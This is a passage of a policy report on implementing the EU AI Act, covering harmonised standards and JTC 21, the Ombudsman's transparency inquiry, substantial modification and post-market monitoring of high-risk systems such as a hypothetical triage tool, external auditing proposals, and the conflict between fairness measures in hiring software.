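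In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure because the AI standards were late. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the enquiry on a draft had a positive outcome, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

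The second change matters most to outsiders, because the enquiry is usually their first chance to see a full draft. A disability organisation could report a serious fault in a draft during the enquiry and still see the same text gain legal effect. The national bodies lose less, because they also state their positions on a draft during the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and says it consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests before adopting them.

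### Who sits on JTC 21

Little data on the committee's membership is public. In March 2025, its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that large technology companies dominate the committee.

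Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. The detailed results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission's figure also combines four groups, so it would be true whether civil society held 5% of the seats or 30%. An "independent" might be a consultant whose clients include AI companies. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a charity may be able to attend only a few.

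EU law gives four organisations a special role in representing interests that standards committees tend to neglect. The Commission pays them annual grants for all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average annual EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
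| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Other participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, the network of Europe's public equality bodies. Civil society therefore has a real presence in JTC 21, including two leadership positions if small businesses are counted. But the ETUC's grant would pay for only a few staff to cover every standard that affects workers, from ladders to software.

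### Who decides

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) called standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. A provider can in theory ignore the standards and work out for itself what the law requires, but following them is cheaper and safer. It can also allow biometric providers to use internal control.

If companies treat standards as rules, it matters who can reject them. The European Parliament voted on the AI Act, but it has no binding veto over a harmonised standard. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that consumer organisations struggle to take part in standards work because they lack money, and that most of the communities AI might harm have no experience of it. They acknowledge that even ordinary safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act is new in how many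 questions about rights it adds.

Critics also see a constitutional risk. Under the Meroni doctrine, which dates from two 1958 rulings, EU institutions may not delegate broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. Harmonised standards avoid this problem as long as they count as voluntary private documents. If courts instead treat the standards bodies as rule-makers, they might conclude that the Commission has unlawfully delegated its powers.

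The Court of Justice came close to this question in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed rock that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The case depended partly on a European standard for such rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and a check of the final text before publication.

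Unlawful delegation is harder to argue because a public institution decides whether a standard takes legal effect. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. If two drafts on human oversight both satisfy the Act, the Commission cannot insist on the stricter one. The Act's requirements are so general that many different texts could satisfy them, and the standards committee chooses among them.

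In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) consider how standards bodies could handle "hard normative questions". The bodies could answer these questions themselves, but standardisation is a technical discussion that tends to exclude the public, so their answers would lack democratic legitimacy. They could also adopt whatever consensus already exists in society, as one major standards body has often done. But there is no consensus to adopt where people disagree, for instance about whether an employer should favour equally qualified applicants from an under-represented group.

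### Who knows the law of rights

EU equality law shows why competence to judge rights questions matters. A rule or practice that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court must consider the employer's aim and whether a less harmful practice could have achieved it. The same gap between men and women could therefore be lawful in one job and unlawful in another, and the provider of CV-ranking software may not know which jobs its customers will use it to fill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that precise standards are hard to write for risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

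The Commission's own criteria for reviewing standards add to the difficulty. They come from a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC for all kinds of products, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A trampoline standard can meet all three criteria, but for discrimination they conflict. A committee that sets a precise limit on the gap between men and women has interpreted the law, while one that sets no limit leaves the choice to whoever applies the standard.

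Human oversight raises a similar problem. According to the same checklist, requirements should concern the product and not a company's competence or resources. A standard can therefore require a button that lets the recruiter set a ranking aside, but whether the recruiter uses it depends on training, workload and what the boss will think. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that a leaked draft of the Act required providers to specify measures ensuring that overseers could disregard the system without fear of negative consequences. The Commission dropped this requirement from its published proposal and stressed the user's discretion in organising its own staff. The final Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, but much of what makes oversight adequate still lies outside a product standard.

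The Commission asked for expertise in fundamental rights on the committee, but most of the experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. They cited the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. People who know rights law may also need time to learn how to write a standard, and the committee's secretariat reported that many of its experts were new to drafting.

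Of the three problems, lack of competence is probably the easiest to reduce. Equinet's members handle discrimination cases, and more funding would let more people with that experience attend. But even a committee of discrimination lawyers would have no more of a mandate than the present one.

### Who can read and contest the text

A European standard usually costs a few hundred euros, and national standards bodies own the copyright. Drafts are harder to obtain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help outsiders follow the work, tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national bodies for details. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or who the speakers work for, without prior consent.

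The Court of Justice changed the law on public access to finished standards in *Public.Resource.Org* in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, including one on children's chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law is, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

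The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards cited in the Official Journal, which should now include EN 18286, the quality management standard. The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes, because these have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, apart from the enquiry, the public has a right to see a standard only once it is too late to influence it.

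Corporate Europe Observatory challenged this secrecy in July 2025 by complaining about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants and the minutes of its meetings, and to improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile the Court's rulings with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced.

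The Commission replied that it did not hold the minutes or the experts' affiliations. It rejected the suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to allow experts with a commercial interest, but it does not justify hiding who they are. The Commission also said that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. That is a fair concern about drafts, since the organisations' members sell the finished texts, but publishing a list of the experts' employers would hardly reduce sales.

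In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's narrow reading is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it subjected their texts to meaningful review, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. But she also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office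 announced the result on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her remit.

The outcome supports the critics' argument about public access more than their argument about legitimacy. Anjinho was satisfied with the Commission's control over the standards, but not with how much the public can see of how they are made.

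### The standardisers' reply

Defenders of the process say critics exaggerate how much is decided in a standard. Parliament and the member states set the aims in the Act, and the committee only describes ways to achieve them. Equality law also still applies, so a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim even if the Milan company follows every harmonised standard.

Equality bodies already rule on algorithmic discrimination without a technical standard. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements.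 Equality law can thus correct a bad standard, but only after people have been harmed and someone has gathered the evidence.

The Commission's review of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 also lends some support to this case. The Commission decided that following the standard was not enough to meet Article 17, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's scientific service, explains that international standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. For example, an organisation might worry that biased rankings of job applicants will lead to a lawsuit, while the risk to an applicant is losing the job.

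Another reply is that a standard need not settle the value question. The Joint Research Centre thinks it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for every high-risk system. It wants standards to specify how a provider should choose them, what the provider must consider and what evidence it must keep. This weakens the objection that an unelected committee decides what is fair, but it raises the opposite objection, which Napolitano makes in her title. She says prEN 18283, a draft standard on bias that opened for public comment in October 2026, will help determine what counts as fair under Article 10.

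Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default" as a way out of this dilemma. A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would make the ethical decision. If the Milan company's software shortlisted 20 of every 100 men and 16 of every 100 equally qualified women, a committee setting a threshold would have to decide whether that gap was acceptable. Under a disclosure standard, the company would have to measure the gap in a prescribed way and publish it. The standard could also require the company to say whom it had consulted. An employer, its works council or an equality body could then decide whether the software was acceptable for a particular job.

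Disclosure leaves the provider less freedom than a standard that only prescribes a process, because the provider cannot pick a flattering measure and withhold the rest. The committee still has to choose which groups and figures the provider reports, but that is a smaller decision than setting a limit. The main weakness is that recipients may not act on the information. An employer might buy the software anyway because it saves time, and applicants cannot choose which software ranks them. Disclosure therefore works best where someone, such as a works council with a right to be consulted, has the power to refuse.

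A standard that required publication would also add a duty that legislators left out of the Act. The Commission might hesitate to cite it, and companies that disliked it could try to show conformity in another way.

Finally, common specifications offer a public alternative to private standards. Anyone can read them free of charge, which would largely solve the problem of access to the final text. The Commission adopts them with a committee of member states, so the decision would rest with an institution that answers to Parliament. However, Parliament would still have no veto, and the Commission's officials would face the same hard questions about discrimination.

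The Commission has so far been reluctant to use this fallback. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed a regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. It aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. That would help companies waiting for standards, but could leave civil society groups with small staffs even less time to study the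 drafts.

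## The case for continuing audit instead of a one-time certificate

A provider whose system passes an assessment in March may be selling different software by June because its engineers have retrained the model, customers have connected new data, or a supplier has replaced a component. The laboratory's report on the Hamburg airport gate, for example, covers only the version the laboratory tested.

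Supporters of continuing audit think a one-time assessment goes out of date too quickly to be worth much by itself. They want someone, preferably from outside the company, to keep examining a system for as long as people use it. The AI Act instead requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, exempts changes the provider planned in advance, and makes the provider monitor its own system after sale.

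### What counts as a new system

A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. To qualify, the change must also affect compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or alter the system's intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, even if only an existing customer will use it.

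The wording leaves some doubt about how serious the effect must be. The article says compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The article is the binding text, but a cautious provider would keep the recital in mind.

Older EU product law offers some guidance on reassessing changed products. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, as summarised in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), treats a changed product as new if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and creates a different hazard or a higher risk. The manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, so a second assessment may be much shorter than the first.

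For systems that keep learning in use, changes in performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible in the first assessment. A notified body can object to a plan that would permit almost anything, but under internal control, nobody outside the company sees the plan unless an authority asks for it.

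### A triage tool with a new language model

Suppose that in 2029 a company in Utrecht sells hospitals a tool that reads a nurse's notes on each patient arriving at the emergency department and assigns the patient a high or low priority. The tool runs on a large language model rented from a supplier. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list. The tool is probably also a medical device that needs a notified body, in which case the assessment follows medical device law.

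In the original assessment, the tool wrongly gives low priority to 5 of every 100 urgent patients, and to 6 of every 100 urgent patients over 80. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer one, while the company changes none of its own code. The tool now misses 4 of every 100 urgent patients overall, but 12 of every 100 among those over 80.

If the company had no plan for the replacement, this is very likely a substantial modification. The average has improved, but the accuracy figures in the instructions are wrong for older patients, who now face twice the risk. Other changes to the same tool would have different results:

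| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model without a plan, and errors double for patients over 80 | Yes | Nobody planned the change, and it affects accuracy |
| The supplier replaces the model, and the results stay within limits that the assessment covered | Probably not | The provider planned for the change |
| The company retrains the tool every month on new records of the same kind | Depends | The procedure and its limits may or may not have been part of the assessment |
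| A hospital starts using the tool to allocate intensive-care beds | Yes | The intended purpose is different |
| A hospital lowers the cut-off for high priority in the settings menu | Unclear | The code is the same, but the risks may shift |
| The company repairs a security fault, and the tool's results stay the same | No | This is maintenance |
| An epidemic brings in a different mix of patients | No | Nobody has changed the system |

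The second row is open to doubt. A plan could fix a set of test cases and a maximum error rate for each age group, and let the company install any model that passes, but the assessor would then be approving a test for a model that does not yet exist. The explicit exemption covers systems that continue to learn, which hardly describes a supplier replacing the model. The company would therefore have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes anything "foreseen or planned". Schnurr treats the replacement of an underlying model as an open question, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

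The company may not know that the model has changed. According to Schnurr, the Act has few rules on how companies along the supply chain should tell one another about modifications. It does require a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's Digital Omnibus explicitly added AI models to this duty and made breaches punishable by fines. The Utrecht company would be wise to include in that agreement advance notice of new versions and a right to keep using the old model until it has tested the new one.

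A company might want to test a new model on real patients before deploying it. The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These rules require a testing plan, supervision by an authority and, generally, participants' informed consent. Software companies often test more casually, by sending a random share of users to the new version and comparing the results. Schnurr notes that an authority could regard this either as research or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could trigger a new assessment.

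A hospital that makes the substantial modification becomes the provider and has to arrange the assessment. The Utrecht company must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. Few hospitals are likely to realise that changing the tool's purpose could make them responsible for a conformity assessment.

### When an updated system is still the same system

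The rules on modification assume that people can tell whether an updated system is still the one that was assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, examines this assumption with a triage case of his own. During a respiratory disease outbreak, a provider retrains its tool every night for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups and explanations of what would have given a patient a higher priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee.

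Clinicians reviewing patient charts find that the system's explanations have become empty and no longer help them talk to families, though accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system has not changed. Many of the clinicians want a full reassessment. A provider that monitored only accuracy would have missed the fault.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same technical function, "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level". The profile consists of documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and the level is a combined score for how well the system meets them. In the triage case, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, and the need for retraining suggests that the level had dropped. The result is a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes.

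Ferrario finds the first two parts already in the AI Act, in its rules on intended purpose and its requirements for high-risk systems. The Act has no equivalent of the combined score. He would divide the score into a few broad bands, so that a fall from one band to the next would prompt a reassessment but small fluctuations would not.

The bands would spare providers a new assessment after every minor update, but a combined score can hide serious harm. Suppose the Utrecht tool's score is the average of the share of urgent patients over 80 that it finds and a rating of its explanations. If the share falls from 0.94 to 0.88 and the rating rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the score rises from 0.82 to 0.84, even though the tool misses twice as many of these patients. Under the Act, providers also cannot offset a failure on one requirement with a good result on another. Separate limits for each measure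 would fit the law better, and the combined score could serve at most as an additional warning.

Ferrario's criticism of planning in advance is stronger. He calls it "practically untenable" to expect a provider to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially for generative AI. His argument is conceptual, and he did not try the test on a working product. But the Utrecht company's situation supports him, because it cannot analyse a model its supplier has not yet built.

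AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, make the problem harder. An agent that stores memories and adjusts to feedback can behave differently in June than in March even if nobody has updated it. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted. This seems right, because a provider that cannot trace the changes cannot show that they stayed within the limits it had assessed. Agents with detailed logs and restricted memory may still be able to comply.

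### What the provider has to monitor

Rules on modification are not enough because, as the last row of the table shows, the triage tool can become dangerous during an epidemic even though its software stays the same. The Act relies on post-market monitoring to catch this. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and evaluate whether the system still complies.

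The provider's plan for monitoring the system is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. Under the Digital Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for systems listed in Annex III. The European Union wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation, but this means two providers of triage tools may measure different things.

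Monitoring can be slow to detect a decline in performance. Suppose the share of urgent patients the tool misses rises from 5% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs results for roughly 400 urgent patients. If it treats ten urgent patients a day, that takes about 40 days. If only one urgent patient in ten is over 80, detecting the same rise in that group takes about 400 days. Staff would also have to check afterwards which patients had really been urgent.

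Pooling data makes detection much faster. Ferrario's fictional provider has sold its tool to twelve institutions, and twelve hospitals of this size could together detect the rise among patients over 80 in about a month. But the pooled figures mean little if each hospital has adjusted its copy differently. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system, so an authority that found a fault in one hospital's copy would have to decide for itself whether the other eleven need the same correction.

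Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the share of urgent patients missed by half a percentage point, it rises from 5% to 10%, although no single update looks serious. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, which would add to companies' work. He would otherwise keep routine updates outside the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. The views are his own, but the series in which his paper appeared had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in few reassessments.

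Some faults appear only when systems work together. In an example from Schnurr's paper, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold using the first one's risk estimate. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. The alarm system now receives estimates that mean something slightly different from those its maker tested it with, and it may perform worse. Neither maker has substantially modified its product, and each may see nothing wrong in its own monitoring data. Somebody has to examine the two systems together, and only the hospital sees both.

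### Who would do the auditing

Provider monitoring has the same weakness as internal control, because the company decides what to look for and has reasons to be satisfied with what it finds. Several proposals would assign monitoring to outside auditors instead. They differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays, how much the auditor can see and what happens after a bad result.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on auditing in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It focuses mainly on auditors whom the company does not hire or pay, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, who choose their own targets and publish what they find. But the company can shut them out, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on the platform. The paper therefore recommends legal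 access and protection from retaliation for qualified outsiders, a public board to oversee auditors, and a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide where to look.

When an outsider finds a problem, the finding has no legal effect unless someone with authority acts on it. Global Witness's investigation of Facebook's job advertisements mattered because equality bodies in the Netherlands and France took it up.

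*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate of serious errors in triage. Each AI provider would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to develop better methods and would decide what access they need. A regulator that let its clients miss the government's targets could lose its licence.

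Private regulators could bring technical expertise into regulation faster than a ministry could hire it. But the provider chooses and pays its regulator, so the system depends on the government noticing when a regulator is too lenient. This is feasible for errors that hospitals can count, but much harder for rare disasters, because a careless regulator could go years without one.

Bills in US states propose independent verification organisations on similar lines. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers that apply voluntarily. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its system. It would lose that protection if it lost the certificate, which gives it a financial reason to take a bad finding seriously. The protection would also shift part of the risk to injured people, who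 would find it harder to win compensation if the verifier had made a mistake. The bill did not pass in 2025.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a programme for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. It proposes that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models, with access to confidential information. Its four levels of assurance range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. As long as such audits are voluntary, a bad result would matter mainly to customers, insurers and investors, and only if they heard about it.

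The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers that these proposals call for. The office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems under its direct supervision. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, to preserve data and documents, and to admit inspectors to its premises. If it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of supervision from the company. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily payments until it complies, on top of the ordinary fines.

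Here the public authority appoints the auditor, and the company cannot replace one it dislikes. But the office does not have to use outside auditors, and the law sets no timetable for audits. National authorities would still oversee the Utrecht tool and most AI in regulated products.

The revised Article 77 also gives some public bodies access. An equality body investigating the Milan company's CV-ranking software can ask the market surveillance authority for any documents it needs for its work, and the authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary. The article does not cover academics, journalists or campaign groups.

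### How much an auditor needs to see

An auditor with no special access can submit invented patient cases to the triage tool and record its answers. This may be enough to show that the tool treats two patients differently when only their age differs. To measure how often the tool fails real patients, the auditor also needs real records and must know what happened to those patients.

Such data can be more useful than access to the model. If a hospital gave an auditor the records of 400 urgent patients over 80, the auditor could detect the rise from 6 to 12 missed patients in 100 without seeing the model's parameters. The provider should never have used these records, because a tool can perform well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB expects notified bodies to need access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, to independent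 data for additional tests. The EU is building a shared system for health data that could supply the independent data, but Team-NB does not expect it to be fully in place when the high-risk duties begin.

Access to the model's parameters and training data matters more when the auditor wants to know why a tool fails, or whether it contains a fault that ordinary cases would not trigger. A notified body can ask for the parameters as a last resort, but the provider of the Utrecht tool does not have them, because the supplier keeps the model on its own computers. Unless the agreement between the two companies covers such requests, the notified body may be unable to examine the model.

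### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers object to the phrase "one-time certificate" because a notified body's certificate expires, and the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex 7* includes surveillance while the certificate is valid. An outside researcher who finds a fault in an AI triage tool can publish an article about it, but lacks a notified body's power to take away the company's right to sell the tool.

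Periodic audits and the duty to report planned changes are a good safeguard for systems that have a notified body, but they do nothing for CV-ranking software and the many other systems under internal control. Even with a notified body, audits may be too rare. If a supplier updated its model every month, auditors who came once a year would see one version in twelve. The duty to report planned changes helps only if the provider knows about the changes and recognises that they matter.

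Certifiers also argue that audits without fixed criteria produce results that nobody can compare. One auditor might measure how many urgent patients over 80 a triage tool misses, while another studies whether nurses understand a rival tool's explanations. Even if both reports were excellent, a hospital choosing between the tools would not know which is safer.

Supporters of continuing audit can accept much of this without giving up outside access. For triage tools, a standard or a regulator could require every provider to report the share of urgent patients missed, by age group and at fixed intervals, and set a limit that triggers a new assessment. Auditors could still look for other problems, such as the empty explanations in Ferrario's case, which nobody had thought to measure. The monitoring plan is an obvious place for the fixed requirements, because the provider already has to write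 one and an assessor can check it before the product goes on sale. But providers do not have to publish their monitoring results, so hospitals could compare tools only if their contracts required providers to share the figures.

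## Can fairness be certified?

A certifier could check a specific fairness requirement, such as a limit on the share of urgent patients that a triage tool may miss in each age group. But someone would first have to decide whether to measure missed patients, false alarms, or the share of each group that gets a high priority. These measures often conflict, so a tool that treats two groups equally by one measure may have to treat them unequally by another. A certificate that called a system "fair" without naming the measure would therefore mean very little.

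### Three ways to measure it

Suppose the Milan company's CV-ranking software divides applicants into those the recruiter should interview and those to reject. Suppose also, unrealistically, that a certifier knows which applicants would do the job well. The certifier could compare two groups in three ways:

- Selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio: the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.
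- Equal error rates: the software makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects.
- Equal predictive value: a selected applicant is equally likely to be suitable, whichever group he or she belongs to.

People have good reasons to care about each of these measures. Suitable applicants care about error rates because they want the software to recognise them as often as it recognises suitable applicants from other groups. Recruiters care about predictive value because a lower value for one group gives them a reason to distrust the software's choices from that group. Someone who thinks that past exclusion explains most of the differences between groups may care only about the rate at which each group gets interviews.

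Several of these measures have other names in CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, the European edition of an international technical report on bias. Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, equalized odds means equal false positive and false negative rates, and equality of opportunity means equal false negative rates. Predictive equality means equal false positive rates, not equal predictive value. A technical report gives information but sets no requirements, so a system cannot pass or fail it.

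In hiring, only the selection rate is easy to calculate. Nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so the error rates are unknown, and the predictive value is known only for the people hired. That is a practical reason to certify the selection-rate ratio, but it does not make the ratio the best measure of fairness.

### Why the measures conflict

Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that is suitable. FNR stands for the false negative rate and PPV for the predictive value. The software correctly selects a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each suitable person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people on average. Multiplying the two and dividing by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − p, gives:

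false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose half of group A is suitable but only a fifth of group B, and both groups have a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%. The false positive rate is then 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

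The table shows this case for 1,000 applicants in each group, and two attempts to treat group B more equally without changing how group A is treated.

| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants selected | 500 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
| Suitable among those selected | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 at best |
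| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% at best |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% at best |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% at best |
| Selection-rate ratio, B to A | – | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The software equalises the error rates by selecting another 120 unsuitable people from group B, which does not help the 40 suitable people it wrongly rejected. Using a separate cut-off for each group to reach any of these results could also count as direct discrimination.

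The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, in a paper about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true, because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016. A risk score can mean the same thing in both groups, and also have the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

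These results rule out exact equality, but a certification scheme can allow a tolerance, so the conflict is serious only when the groups' base rates differ widely. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates in the example would be 20% and 16.4%, and a scheme that allowed a gap of five percentage points could accept them.

The base rates may also be wrong. If "suitable" means that past managers rated a person well, and those managers underrated women, the lower base rate for women partly reflects the managers' prejudice. The arithmetic would still hold, but equal predictive value would mean that the system predicts the managers' opinions equally well for men and women. A certifier would have to find out where the suitability data came from before calculating anything.

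### How fragile a pass mark is

The best-known pass mark for selection rates is the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact. The rule was meant to start an inquiry, and the employer can still try to justify the practice.

Suppose an employer selects 12 of 40 women and 20 of 50 men. The rates are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75, and the employer fails. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would be 0.81 and it would pass. With groups this small, software that ignored sex would produce a gap at least as large about a third of the time.

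In large groups the rule has the opposite fault. If software selected 3,300 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio would be 0.825 and the software would pass, even though chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The agencies anticipated both problems and allowed for exceptions when numbers are small or a smaller gap is statistically and practically significant. A certifier that applies those exceptions must use judgement, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

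Testing each tool separately can also hide their combined effect. If an employer uses a CV filter, an online test and a video interview, and women pass each one at 85% of the men's rate, all three tools meet the four-fifths rule. But women pass the whole process at only 61% of the men's rate (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

### Missing data on protected groups

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing who belongs to which group. CVs usually reveal an applicant's sex and approximate age, but seldom ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats the last four as special categories of data and prohibits processing them, with some exceptions.

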